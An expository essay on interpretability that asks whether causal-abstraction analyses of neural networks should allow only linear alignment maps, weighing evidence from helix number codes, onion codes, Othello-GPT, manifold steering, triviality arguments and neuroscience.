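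Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found such cycles in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They proposed that the models store a number *a* as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and with C a matrix that they fitted to the activations. With a single period, the points would wind around a line like a spiral staircase.

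To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a sum a′ + b, replaced its activations for a′ with the helix's prediction for *a*, and measured how much this raised the score, or logit, of the correct answer to a + b. The real activations for *a* raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by only 3.09. Keeping just the nine most variable dimensions of the real activations raised it by 6.13, so the helix captured more than the largest patterns of variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the nine dimensions on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), integer division and a simple equation. The models may store numbers in additional ways for those tasks.

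Olah and Adam Jermyn (2024) proposed a definition of a non-linear feature manifold, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the helix satisfies it, partly because numbers left out of the fit fall between their neighbours on the curve. They present this as further evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. They are right if that form says that every feature is a single direction. But the formula for the helix multiplies nine functions of *a* by a fixed matrix, so the whole helix lies in a nine-dimensional linear subspace, and a linear alignment map can swap all nine coordinates at once.

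The computation on the helix is non-linear. To add two numbers, the model has to rotate one angle by another, as on a clock face, and the cosine of a sum is

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ.

These products are not a linear function of the four numbers on the right. A network can hold its variables in linear subspaces and still compute non-linearly between layers, so non-linear computation is not evidence against any version of the bet. Circles and helices refute the claim about single directions, but they are not evidence against the subspace version, however strongly it is stated.

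### Onion codes

Csordás and colleagues found a representation that a subspace can't contain. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of thirty. The vector has to hold the whole sequence by the end of the input, so the natural hypothesis is that each position has its own subspace. They searched for these subspaces with a version of DAS that also learned how many dimensions each position needed. When that failed for smaller networks, they looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols.

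The smallest networks had neither. They store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. Suppose that the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence "b a b" is then

e(b) + 0.1e(a) + 0.01e(b) = 1.01e(b) + 0.1e(a),

where e(b) is the vector for "b". The network outputs the largest component, "b", and feeds it back in as its next input. It then subtracts e(b), which leaves "a" as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

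No linear swap can isolate the second position. Changing "a" to "b" in the first position changes the vector by v = e(b) − e(a), while the same change in the second position adds 0.1v. A linear swap multiplies the difference between source and base by a fixed matrix Q, so it leaves the first position unchanged only if Qv = 0. But then Q(0.1v) = 0, and the second position is unchanged too. This proof holds exactly only for the simplified code, because the scale factors in the trained networks can differ from neuron to neuron.

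For the real networks, the evidence is experimental. These are the percentages of test sequences that the networks repeated correctly and of interventions that succeeded:

| Size of the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sequence | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear, one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, one subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
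| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The linear failures don't seem to come from a weak search. DAS succeeded on networks of the same small size that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs and so couldn't peel off stored symbols. The onion intervention succeeded only 21% of the time when the experimenters prevented it from scaling symbols by position in the usual way. They also observed that the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the vector, all close gradually together in a small network but close sharply at different positions in a large one.

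The last row should be read with caution, because the onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have a linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that its scaling factors can imitate the sharp gates closely enough for it to work. Its success alone therefore doesn't show which code a network uses, and the case that the small networks use an onion code also depends on the failure of the linear interventions and on the gates.

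*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activations are a sum of one vector for each active feature, from linear accessibility, where the next layer can read each feature with a linear probe. Onion codes are sums of vectors, so they are linearly represented, but they are not linearly accessible because the vectors for "b in position 1" and "b in position 2" point the same way. Linear alignment maps fail on onion codes because they need accessibility, since the swap has to pick out one variable while ignoring the others.

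Onion codes refute the strong version if it covers all networks. They don't refute the middle version, even for this one task, because the larger networks solve it with linear subspaces. A vector of 64 numbers has little room for the roughly 300 directions needed to store each symbol at each position separately, while an onion code needs only 30. It is unclear whether language models are similarly short of room, since they are far larger but also have far more to store. Csordás and colleagues argue that onion codes could appear in language models too, but they haven't tested this. Onion codes also suit only tasks that read a sequence out in a fixed order, because the network can't reach an inner layer directly.

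### Othello

Evidence from another network, a GPT model trained on records of Othello games, first seemed to refute the bet on linearity and then seemed to confirm it. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board. Li and colleagues (2023) described each square as black, white or empty, and reported that the model represented the state of the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) described the squares from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, as "mine", "theirs" or empty. In those terms, the model's representation of the board was linear. Engels and colleagues now cite the Othello work among the evidence for one-dimensional linear representations.

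The two descriptions are related by the XNOR function, as are the variables of the re-encoded circuit. If a square holds a disc, the disc is black exactly when "the disc is mine" and "black is to move" are both true or both false. A network that stores "mine" and "black to move" along two directions therefore has no direction for "black". Linear tools will do badly at finding "black", but a non-linear probe will succeed by combining the two stored values.

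A sceptic can object that this result protected the hypothesis from refutation. Researchers found a variable that the network didn't encode linearly, replaced it with one that it did, and counted the outcome as a success. Some such replacement always exists, so a rule that allowed any replacement would turn every failure into a confirmation. If the hypothesis is that networks linearly encode every variable a researcher might name, then the result for "black" refutes it, whatever researchers find about "mine".

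But the bet is about the variables the network uses, and the new description has a justification that doesn't depend on linearity. The rules of Othello are the same for both players. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can use one procedure for both players, whereas one that represents them as "black" and "white" needs two procedures or an extra step. A careful analyst could therefore have proposed the new variables before running any probe. The new description could also have failed a test, because it predicts that changing a square's representation along the "mine" direction should alter which moves the network treats as legal.

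So the episode supports the bet, though less than an unaided success would have. It confirmed that this network encodes "mine" and "theirs" linearly, and expecting linear encodings gave researchers a reason to look for those variables. The finding would have been much weaker evidence if Nanda and colleagues had tried hundreds of descriptions and kept whichever one was linear.

### Curved geometry in language models

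Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although they were aware of the onion codes and the circles. The most direct challenge since then is *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which Geiger co-authored. It argues that interventions should follow the curves on which activations naturally lie.

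They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activations from one answer to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, but along a straight line it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours.

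To measure how natural the answers were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives when nobody intervenes, and added up how far each path strayed from it. The total deviation was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones on weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 on ages. Averaged over the four tasks, straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far as curved ones. The lengths of the curved paths also matched the changes in behaviour much better than those of the straight paths. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for curved paths and 0.36 for straight ones.

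They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the model's answers change naturally. For weekdays, the resulting paths fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the match is far from complete.

These results are evidence against a common way of steering language models, which adds increasing multiples of a fixed vector on the assumption that behaviour will change in proportion. They are not evidence against linear alignment maps, because an interchange intervention replaces the position for Monday, say, with the position for Thursday and never uses a point in between. The straight and curved paths share those end points. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, so a linear map can locate the whole curve. Their results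 refute the idea that distances and midpoints in that subspace can be interpreted as if the representation were flat.

One of their experiments comes closer to a counterexample. They assigned arbitrary words to the 25 squares of a grid and gave the model a long random walk over the squares. From the walk alone, the model learned which words are neighbours, and its activations formed a sheet shaped roughly like half a sphere. Moving along one coordinate changed the row and kept the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. Row and column are therefore two variables on one curved surface, and it is unclear whether each has its own linear subspace.

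A simplified sheet shows how this could fail. Let the row be *x*, the column *y*, and the height of the sheet √(1 − x² − y²). The base has row 0 and column 0.6, and the source has row 0.6 and column 0, so both have height 0.8. Swapping only the row gives the point (0.6, 0.6, 0.8), which is off the sheet, because the sheet's height at that row and column is 0.53. If later layers don't use the height, row and column are still linear despite the curve. If later layers do use it, they may respond wrongly, and no linear swap of the row alone will be quite right. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the sheet with straight paths between squares rather than searching for separate row and column subspaces, so their result doesn't show which of these is the case.

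They do propose a replacement for linear maps. In their view, the right units for causal analysis are the coordinates along such curves and sheets, and requiring the sheets to fit naturally occurring activations would help exclude the degenerate maps of the triviality theorem. For a single circle, their proposal differs little from a linear alignment map, because the map can find the plane and we can then read the day from the angle. For two variables on one sheet, the two approaches could give different results.

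None of this 2026 work overturns what Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote. Karkada and colleagues predicted curves that linear probes can read, and Feucht and colleagues isolated the intermediate variables of a computation in linear subspaces. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the model's answers directly and left intermediate variables to future work. The lack of a known counterexample is weaker evidence than it seems, because most searches for causal variables could not have found one. The row and column of the grid would be a good place to look for a counterexample.

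## The charge that the restriction is an arbitrary convenience

Researchers have good evidence that language models encode some variables linearly, but they apply the linear restriction to every variable they look for. A critic can argue that they do so mainly because it suits them:

1. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't mention linearity.
2. Networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no prior reason to expect them to store variables linearly.
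3. Researchers adopted linear maps because these are easy to train and invert.
4. Causal abstraction needs some limit on alignment maps, but the limit could just as well fall at rotations, at all invertible linear maps or at shallow RevNets.
5. So the choice of linear maps reflects what is convenient for researchers rather than how networks work.

Sutter and colleagues defend the first two premises, and the history of the field gives some support to the others. The earliest methods assigned each variable to its own neurons. When that proved too restrictive, researchers widened the class of maps to include rotations, and they stopped there partly because non-linear maps were harder to implement. The choice of class affects the results. In the re-encoded circuit, the best score for the right equality depended on which maps were allowed.

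### Convenient choices and arbitrary boundaries

The third premise explains why researchers chose linear maps, but a convenient choice can also be a good one. Doctors take temperatures in the mouth or the ear because they are easy to reach, and the readings are useful because they track the temperature deeper in the body. The critic therefore has to show that nothing besides convenience supports linear maps. That is hard to show now that Feucht and colleagues have used linear subspaces to copy activations from one task to another and often got the answers they predicted.

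The second premise also supports the critic's charge less than it seems to. If there is no prior reason to expect linear codes, experiments have to settle whether the codes are linear. Non-linear functions do not require non-linear codes, as the models that add numbers on a helix show.

The fourth premise is mostly right, but it doesn't follow that any class of maps would do. A country could set its voting age at 17 or 19 instead of 18 without much harm, but it couldn't sensibly choose 3. Similarly, requiring each variable to have its own neurons is too narrow for most trained networks, and allowing all invertible functions lets every algorithm pass. Several defensible limits lie between these extremes. If a model stores the days of the week in a plane, rotations, general linear maps and shallow RevNets can all find it, so the choice between them does no harm. When they disagree, as they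 do about the right equality, researchers need a reason to prefer one of them.

### Triviality arguments about rocks

Philosophers of mind have disagreed about a similar boundary since the 1980s. Many cognitive scientists think that having a mind means implementing the right program. Putnam replied that on the obvious definition of "implementing", even a rock implements every program of a certain simple kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument for a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose a rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07. We can then group its states by minute, from s₁ for the first minute to s₇ for the seventh, and define *a* as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through the sequence *abababa*, just as the machine goes through ABABABA.

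A natural objection is that *a* is only a list of unrelated states under one name, not a real state of the rock. The same objection could be made to the right equality in the re-encoded circuit, where "the right pair matches" means that the two stored values are both 1 or both 0. But Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. He objected instead that Putnam had described only what the rock happened to do. Chalmers thought a real implementation must go from *a* to *b* reliably, even if the surroundings change, and must also have the right transitions for states that the machine didn't visit on that run.

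Chalmers then showed that ordinary objects can meet these demands. Suppose one part of an object is a clock, which steps through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and another part is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the machine's actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that begins from a state the machine hasn't visited, and further settings cover any remaining states. The object then implements every machine of this kind that has no inputs. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, Chalmers went on to require that a machine's state have several components, each realised by its own part of the system, with matching causal relations between the parts. The triviality theorem shows that networks can meet even this requirement, because an unrestricted alignment map can define the parts in any way.

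Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that if every system implements every computation, we can't explain or predict a system's behavior by saying which computation it implements. To sort a list of n numbers, selection sort needs a number of steps proportional to n², while merge sort needs a number proportional to n log n. For 1,000 numbers, that is roughly a million steps against ten thousand. But we can't explain why a laptop is slow by saying that it uses selection sort if it also implements merge sort. Nor can we predict a robot's route from its pathfinding algorithm if it implements every pathfinding algorithm.

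Most philosophers have responded by adding constraints. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who did so between 1981 and 2015. Curtis-Trudel distinguishes seven kinds of constraint, including causal structure, naturalness, representation and practical purposes, and thinks none has clearly won. Some of the constraints may also be too weak. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it.

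The linear restriction resembles a naturalness constraint that treats linear subspaces as the natural states. This is easier to defend for a network than for a rock, because the next layer can read a linear subspace directly. But calling a subspace "natural" then means that the next layer can read it easily, which is a claim about the network's mechanism.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to triviality differently. They ask separately whether a network implements an algorithm and whether the algorithm explains what the network does.

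Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that we explain an event by finding what makes a difference to it, so that we know what would have happened in other circumstances and could, in principle, control the outcome. Even an unrestricted alignment map lets us do this, because for any change to the algorithm's variables it specifies a change to the network with the matching effect. These changes are also modular: an experimenter can alter the left equality without disturbing the right equality, and can make the two changes in either order. They are therefore inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm relative to any class of maps, including the class of all maps. The theory of implementation then doesn't have to exclude any maps, so it can't be accused of excluding them arbitrarily.

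However, an implementation claim can be true without explaining much. They think control would be about all we could ask for if we wanted to understand only one network, at one time, on a fixed list of inputs. In practice, we see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know about the rest, and we may also want to know what it will do after further training. Tasks such as judging sameness are also open-ended, so no list of inputs covers them.

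Their example is a child who has learned the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the three-comparison algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the inner state we had identified represented at most sameness within some limited range, rather than sameness in general.

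This prediction works only if matching arrows put the child into the same inner state as matching faces did. Geiger, Harding and Icard call what carries a representation its vehicle. In a network, this might be a subspace of the activations. If an alignment map assigns a variable to a vehicle foreign to the way the system works, there is little reason to expect new inputs to affect that vehicle correctly, and more if the vehicle is native. They suggest that this may partly justify a focus on linear maps. They also expect researchers to find more complicated geometries, and they think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, or between sets of tasks.

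The re-encoded circuit shows how the class of maps can matter for further training. Suppose we freeze the circuit's two stored values and train a new linear output layer to report whether the right pair matches. If the circuit held the right equality in a linear subspace, the new layer could learn this perfectly. But no linear readout of the two stored values is correct in every state. Someone who relied on the non-linear map's perfect score might expect the retraining to succeed, but the lower linear score would have given them reason to doubt it. Linear maps are appropriate for this forecast because the part we retrain is linear. If we added a hidden layer, the circuit could learn the new task, and the linear score would be misleading.

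### What the word "native" commits researchers to

This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the linear restriction more than a convention. Which vehicles are native to a network is a fact about that network, so anyone who defends linear maps as the way to find them is making an empirical claim, one close to the middle version of the linear representation hypothesis. The defence fails wherever that claim is false. A researcher who cares about native vehicles should therefore not insist on linear maps for the small recurrent networks that seem to use onion codes.

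Researchers can define "implements" so that only linear maps count, but this definition doesn't guarantee that an algorithm that meets it will help them predict the network's behaviour.

"Native" also needs a definition, which Geiger, Harding and Icard don't give. If it just means "useful for prediction", then saying that linear maps predict well because they find native vehicles explains nothing, though whether they predict well is still a real question. It would be more informative to call a vehicle native if the network's later layers respond to it as a unit when nobody intervenes. We could then check separately whether a vehicle is native and whether it helps with prediction.

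The standard of prediction must also require success on inputs that differ enough from the old ones. Success on more sentences of the same kind isn't enough, since RevNets achieve it even in language models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested their map on new names, and it failed. That test is closer to replacing the faces with arrows.

Sutter and colleagues found that their eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly throughout a language model's training, while the score of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. They were inclined to count this in favour of the linear representation hypothesis, but said that they couldn't justify the intuition formally. The explanatory standard partly justifies it, because a score can help us predict when a model will succeed at a task only if it changes as the model learns the task. However, the linear map sometimes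 scored higher than the model's accuracy, which weakens this evidence because it suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

### Whether implementation depends on interests

Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. A critic may object that this only moves the arbitrariness from the choice of maps to the choice of aims. If our aims determine the class of maps, and the class determines what a network implements, then what it implements seems to depend on the aims of whoever is studying it.

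Curtis-Trudel answers a similar worry with an example from Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for "the number", we can't answer until we know whether to count cards or packs. There are fifty-two cards and one pack. Our interests decide which of these we count, but they don't affect how many there are. Curtis-Trudel thinks that, likewise, a system implements a computation only relative to some way of regarding it, and that the context can give us good reasons to choose one way over another. Once we have chosen, the claim that the system implements a given computation can still be false. Similarly, whether layer 5 encodes X relative to linear maps doesn't depend on anyone's aims.

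The comparison is limited because the concept "card" fixes what to count before we start, while a class of alignment maps contains many ways of dividing up a layer, and the search picks the one that scores best. With a very wide class, this is like deciding what counts as one object after learning which total someone wants. Relativity to a class is harmless only if researchers name the class in advance and an algorithm can fail under it.

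Interests also affect the choice of algorithm. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that choosing causal variables is a subjective step that the formal theory can neither supply nor validate. Researchers can't learn from the theory that they should look for the left equality, but they can use it to detect a bad choice, because interventions on a poorly chosen variable will fail when the class of maps is restricted.

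Researchers with different aims can therefore reasonably use different classes of maps. Someone who wants to control a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts can use any map that works on those prompts. Someone who wants to know how the model will behave after further training needs a map that finds native vehicles. If one reports that layer 5 encodes X and the other reports that it doesn't, both may be right, as long as each states which class they used. Chalmers could not have accepted this relativity so easily, because he wanted implementation to help determine whether a system has a mind, which he took to be an objective matter.

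### Linear maps in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have already debated much of this. To compare a model with a brain, they fit a function that predicts brain activity from the model's features, or the features from the activity. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vast majority of studies in cognitive neuroscience use linear functions, and that a major reason is that linear regression needs little data and modest computing power. Larger datasets and faster computers have weakened this reason, but many researchers still prefer linear functions on theoretical grounds.

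Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right class of functions depends on the goal. A doctor who wants to predict from brain scans whether a patient's mild impairment will become Alzheimer's disease within a year can use any function that predicts well on new patients. A researcher who wants to know whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better matches a region of visual cortex needs a limited class, because a powerful function could turn early-layer features into late-layer ones. Someone who wants to interpret the weight of each feature needs a linear function, preferably a sparse one with only a few nonzero weights.

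The argument closest to the one about native vehicles is that a linear function imitates what the next brain area could read. Ivanova and colleagues call linear regression "a fairly arbitrary threshold" for this purpose. Real neurons probably read from few inputs and combine them non-linearly, so linear functions can be too restrictive. They can also be too permissive. Brain scans of the primary visual cortex contain large-scale patterns from which a linear function can recover a line's orientation, although these patterns differ from the activity of the neurons that compute orientation. Researchers also decode from recordings of the whole brain, although no brain area reads all of those signals at once.

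Some of these objections are weaker for artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation exactly, and a layer often computes weighted sums over the whole activation vector. The linear threshold is therefore less arbitrary in these networks than in a brain, at least for the first step of a component's computation. Ivanova and colleagues recommend replacing the division between linear and non-linear functions with a graded measure of complexity, but researchers then have to agree on the measure, as the dispute about probes showed.

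Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose to find the class of maps by experiment. They argue that a good model of the brain should be allowed to differ from real brains only in the ways that brains of the same species differ from each other. The right class is the strictest one whose maps predict one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible.

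They first tried this on artificial networks, treating copies of an image-recognition network trained from different random starting points as the animals. In the middle layers, linear regression predicted one copy's activations from another's only moderately well. But the copies were close to linearly related just before each layer applied its activation function, the non-linear step that follows the weighted sums. This function was a version of softplus, which turns each neuron's input *x* into log(1 + eˣ). Thobani and colleagues therefore used maps that undo the softplus, apply a linear map W and then restore the softplus:

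y = softplus(W · softplus⁻¹(x)).

These maps are non-linear, but they have no more parameters than W, so a penalty on parameter count can't exclude them. The network's own mechanism is a reason to prefer them to linear maps.

The softplus maps predicted activations substantially better than linear regression did, and a seven-layer network trained on a million examples did little better still. Thobani and colleagues also measured how well each class distinguishes a network's layers. Let *a* be a layer's average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and *b* its average dissimilarity to different layers. The score is

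(b − a) / max(a, b),

and it is close to 1 when matching layers look alike and different layers don't. A very strict method, which matches individual neurons, did badly because it failed to recognise the same layer in different copies. The seven-layer network made different layers look too similar. The softplus maps scored higher than either of these methods and higher than linear regression.

The results for real brains were less uniform. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the softplus maps predicted responses better than linear regression. In human brain scans, a form of linear regression did best, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of individual neurons' activation functions. The best class therefore depended partly on the measurements. Thobani and colleagues also suspect that the linear step in their maps is too permissive, because individual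 neurons tend to have similar roles in different subjects. They suggest limiting how freely that step can mix neurons.

Interpretability researchers could borrow this method by training several copies of a network and finding the strictest invertible maps that relate them accurately. They would then have measured the boundary, but they would still not know which activations the later layers use, since two copies may share a pattern that neither uses. Copies that differ only in their random starting points may also vary less than the systems a researcher wants to understand, a limitation that Thobani and colleagues acknowledge for brains.

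### Constraints from linguistics

A researcher could also restrict alignment maps by what the variables mean. Salhan and Voudouris propose this for language models in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want researchers to consider only subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules, then test whether each is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour the rule describes.

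One example is a rule of Turkish pronunciation. When the ending *-ge* follows *sen*, the *n* becomes *ŋ*, the last sound in "sing", which is made in the same part of the mouth as *g*. The result is *seŋge*. The *n* does not change before *-de*. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off before *-ge* should produce *senge*, and forcing it on before *-de* should produce *seŋde*. Neither form is normal, so a model that had only memorised correct forms would have no obvious reason to produce them.

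This gives researchers a reason to look for particular variables that is unrelated to geometry or convenience. It also suggests demanding tests, because a feature for the rule should work for any stem that ends in *n*, including invented ones. But linguistic theory mainly restricts the algorithm, and the triviality theorem applies to linguists' algorithms too. Under the theorem's assumptions, one unrestricted map could make a model appear to follow the Turkish rule, and another could make it appear to follow a rival rule that gives the same ordinary pronunciations. The proposal avoids this partly by limiting the search to subspaces, which is already a geometric restriction.

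Restricting the alignment maps also risks circularity. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) presents language models as a source of evidence for linguists. It studies sentences such as "What did she buy?", where "what" stands for the missing object of "buy". If linguists use a theory to decide which maps are admissible, a successful alignment is weaker evidence for that theory. They can reduce the problem by testing rival theories with the same class of maps, but the class must be narrow enough for at least one theory to fail.

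## Evidence that would vindicate or refute the restriction

Researchers who allow only linear maps should be able to say what result would change their minds. If they have made linearity part of the definition of "encoded", no result can refute them, but they can abandon the definition if it proves unfruitful, for example if the variables it picks out predict what networks do no better than others. If they chose linear maps for convenience, they should switch when another class of maps finds more for the same compute. If they chose them because of a simplicity prior, how quickly evidence outweighs that prior depends on how often each kind of search goes wrong. If they chose them because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, they are relying on an empirical claim that evidence could refute.

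The same experiments matter on all four readings, because each is easier to defend if linear maps find the variables that networks use. Researchers can already run three kinds of test:

| Test | Result that favours linear maps | Result that counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Use the located variables to predict when a network will fail on unfamiliar inputs | Linear maps predict at least as well as non-linear maps of the same capacity | Non-linear maps of the same capacity predict better |
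| Search networks that have a known, built-in algorithm | Linear maps find the built-in algorithm and reject its rivals, while non-linear maps accept both | Small non-linear maps also reject the rivals, and find built-in variables that linear maps miss |
| Compare the activations after a swap with those that ordinary inputs produce | Linear swaps work while staying within the normal range | Linear swaps work only outside the normal range, while small non-linear maps work inside it |

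### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If a map has located a variable that a network uses, the variable should help us predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used DAS to locate variables in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to predict which new questions the model would get right. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The model was right 96% of the time on ordinary prompts, 91% after they changed the currency format and 80% after they added typos. Neither change affects the correct answer, so a model that always followed the right algorithm would answer the same way despite them.

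Their best method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether the model will answer correctly on a new sentence. For example, when the task is to name the recipient in a sentence, the variable is whether the recipient's name came first or second. They copy the subspace for this variable from the new sentence into several sentences that the model has already answered correctly. If the model now picks the name in the position that the new sentence requires, the subspace seems to hold the right value, and they predict a correct answer. If the model responds erratically, they predict a mistake.

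Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the names came from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence scored 0.767. With the changed currency format, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such settings. In one of the other two, an instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence did better (0.931 against 0.860).

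Predicting a network's mistakes is a demanding test because the variable has to be wrong when the network is. Geiger, Harding and Icard include a similar requirement in their account of representation. A state represents "these two objects are the same" only if the network can enter that state when the objects differ. If the network then gives the wrong answer, the misrepresentation helps explain why.

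Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict correctness, some on the located variables and others on background features of the same model. On names from another language, probes on the located variables scored 0.806 and those on background features scored 0.541. But on rephrased sentences, the background probes did better, at 0.749 against 0.665. The located variables are therefore useful for predicting correctness, but not consistently better than background features.

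These results show that linear encoding is a fruitful concept, but not that it is more fruitful than non-linear encoding, because all of the maps were linear. Among these maps, those with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, until IIA came close to 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes their variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidates have similar IIA, we might prefer the one that predicts better. We could use the same rule to compare a rotation with a RevNet, without first agreeing on which is simpler.

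Sutter and colleagues came close to this comparison when they used unfamiliar names to test their maps for the recipient-naming task. The non-linear map failed only when the language model had random weights, which showed that its alignment with the random model was spurious. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not shown this. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map's IIA was perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high, so the test found nothing wrong with the non-linear map of that model.

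The gap between the two maps on the trained model has at least two explanations. The model may encode part of the variable non-linearly, or the RevNet may have computed part of it. To decide between them, we need maps of matched capacity. An overly flexible map may do worse on new inputs because it memorised its training inputs, or better because it learned to perform some of the network's computation, and we could not infer from either result how the network encodes the variable.

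Parameter count is too crude for matching the two maps, so we could match them by their performance on a control, as researchers did with probes. We would give both maps the same training examples and the same number of coordinates for the variable. Then, using familiar names, we would shrink the RevNet until it was no better than the linear map at aligning the algorithm with untrained copies of the model. If the smaller RevNet still predicted the trained model's behaviour better on new inputs, it would be harder to attribute its advantage to a general ability to fit data, and the result would count against linearity. If the linear map did as well or better, the result would favour linearity.

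The new inputs must also include cases where variables that always matched in the old inputs differ. For example, a network might take two input bits, copy the first to an inner unit and from there to the output, and ignore the second. If we test it only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), an algorithm that copies the second bit passes every test, because we can align its inner variable with the network's inner unit and every swap has the predicted effect. On the input (1, 0), however, the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The linear restriction doesn't rule out this algorithm, because the alignment map only has to read off single units. We could limit the claim to inputs whose two bits are equal, but it would then cover only the inputs we had already tested.

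*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. If sentiment and topic always change together in our texts, we can't tell whether a model's sentiment variable is independent of its topic variable. For any finite set of test inputs, some other network also agrees with ours on all of them but differs elsewhere. Success on new inputs can therefore make an alignment much more credible without proving it.

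### Networks with a known algorithm

If we train a network to follow an algorithm we have chosen, we can count how often a search finds a variable that isn't there or misses one that is. We can't do this with a language model because nobody knows for certain which algorithm it follows.

Sutter and colleagues did this for a task with three pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs matches. Write *a*, *m* and *c* for the statements that the left, middle and right pairs match. Two algorithms give the same answers:

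- split: (*a* and *m*) or (*m* and *c*)
- factored: *m* and (*a* or *c*)

The split algorithm has the inner variables "*a* and *m*" and "*m* and *c*", while the factored algorithm has *m* and "*a* or *c*". To build the split algorithm into a network, Sutter and colleagues assigned each of the algorithm's inner variables to 12 of the 24 neurons in the network's second layer. They trained the network on ordinary inputs and on swaps of one or both groups of neurons until its outputs matched the algorithm's. They then froze the network and searched it for both algorithms. They repeated the experiment with the factored algorithm built in.

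With linear maps, the split algorithm scored almost perfectly from the second layer onwards in the network built to follow it, while the factored algorithm scored about 75%. In the network built to follow the factored algorithm, that algorithm scored almost perfectly and the split one about 65%. A swap that did nothing would score about 50%. With ten-layer RevNets, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores could no longer be used to tell which algorithm each network was built to follow.

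In the network built to follow the split algorithm, the RevNet must have used traces of the input that remained in the layer but that the split algorithm doesn't need. Two base inputs can both have a mismatched middle pair while only one has a matching outer pair. The split algorithm's variables are false for both inputs, because each variable requires the middle pair to match. If we swap in a matching middle pair, the factored algorithm outputs yes for the base with a matching outer pair and no for the other. A map that used only the split algorithm's variables couldn't distinguish the two bases, so it couldn't get both right.

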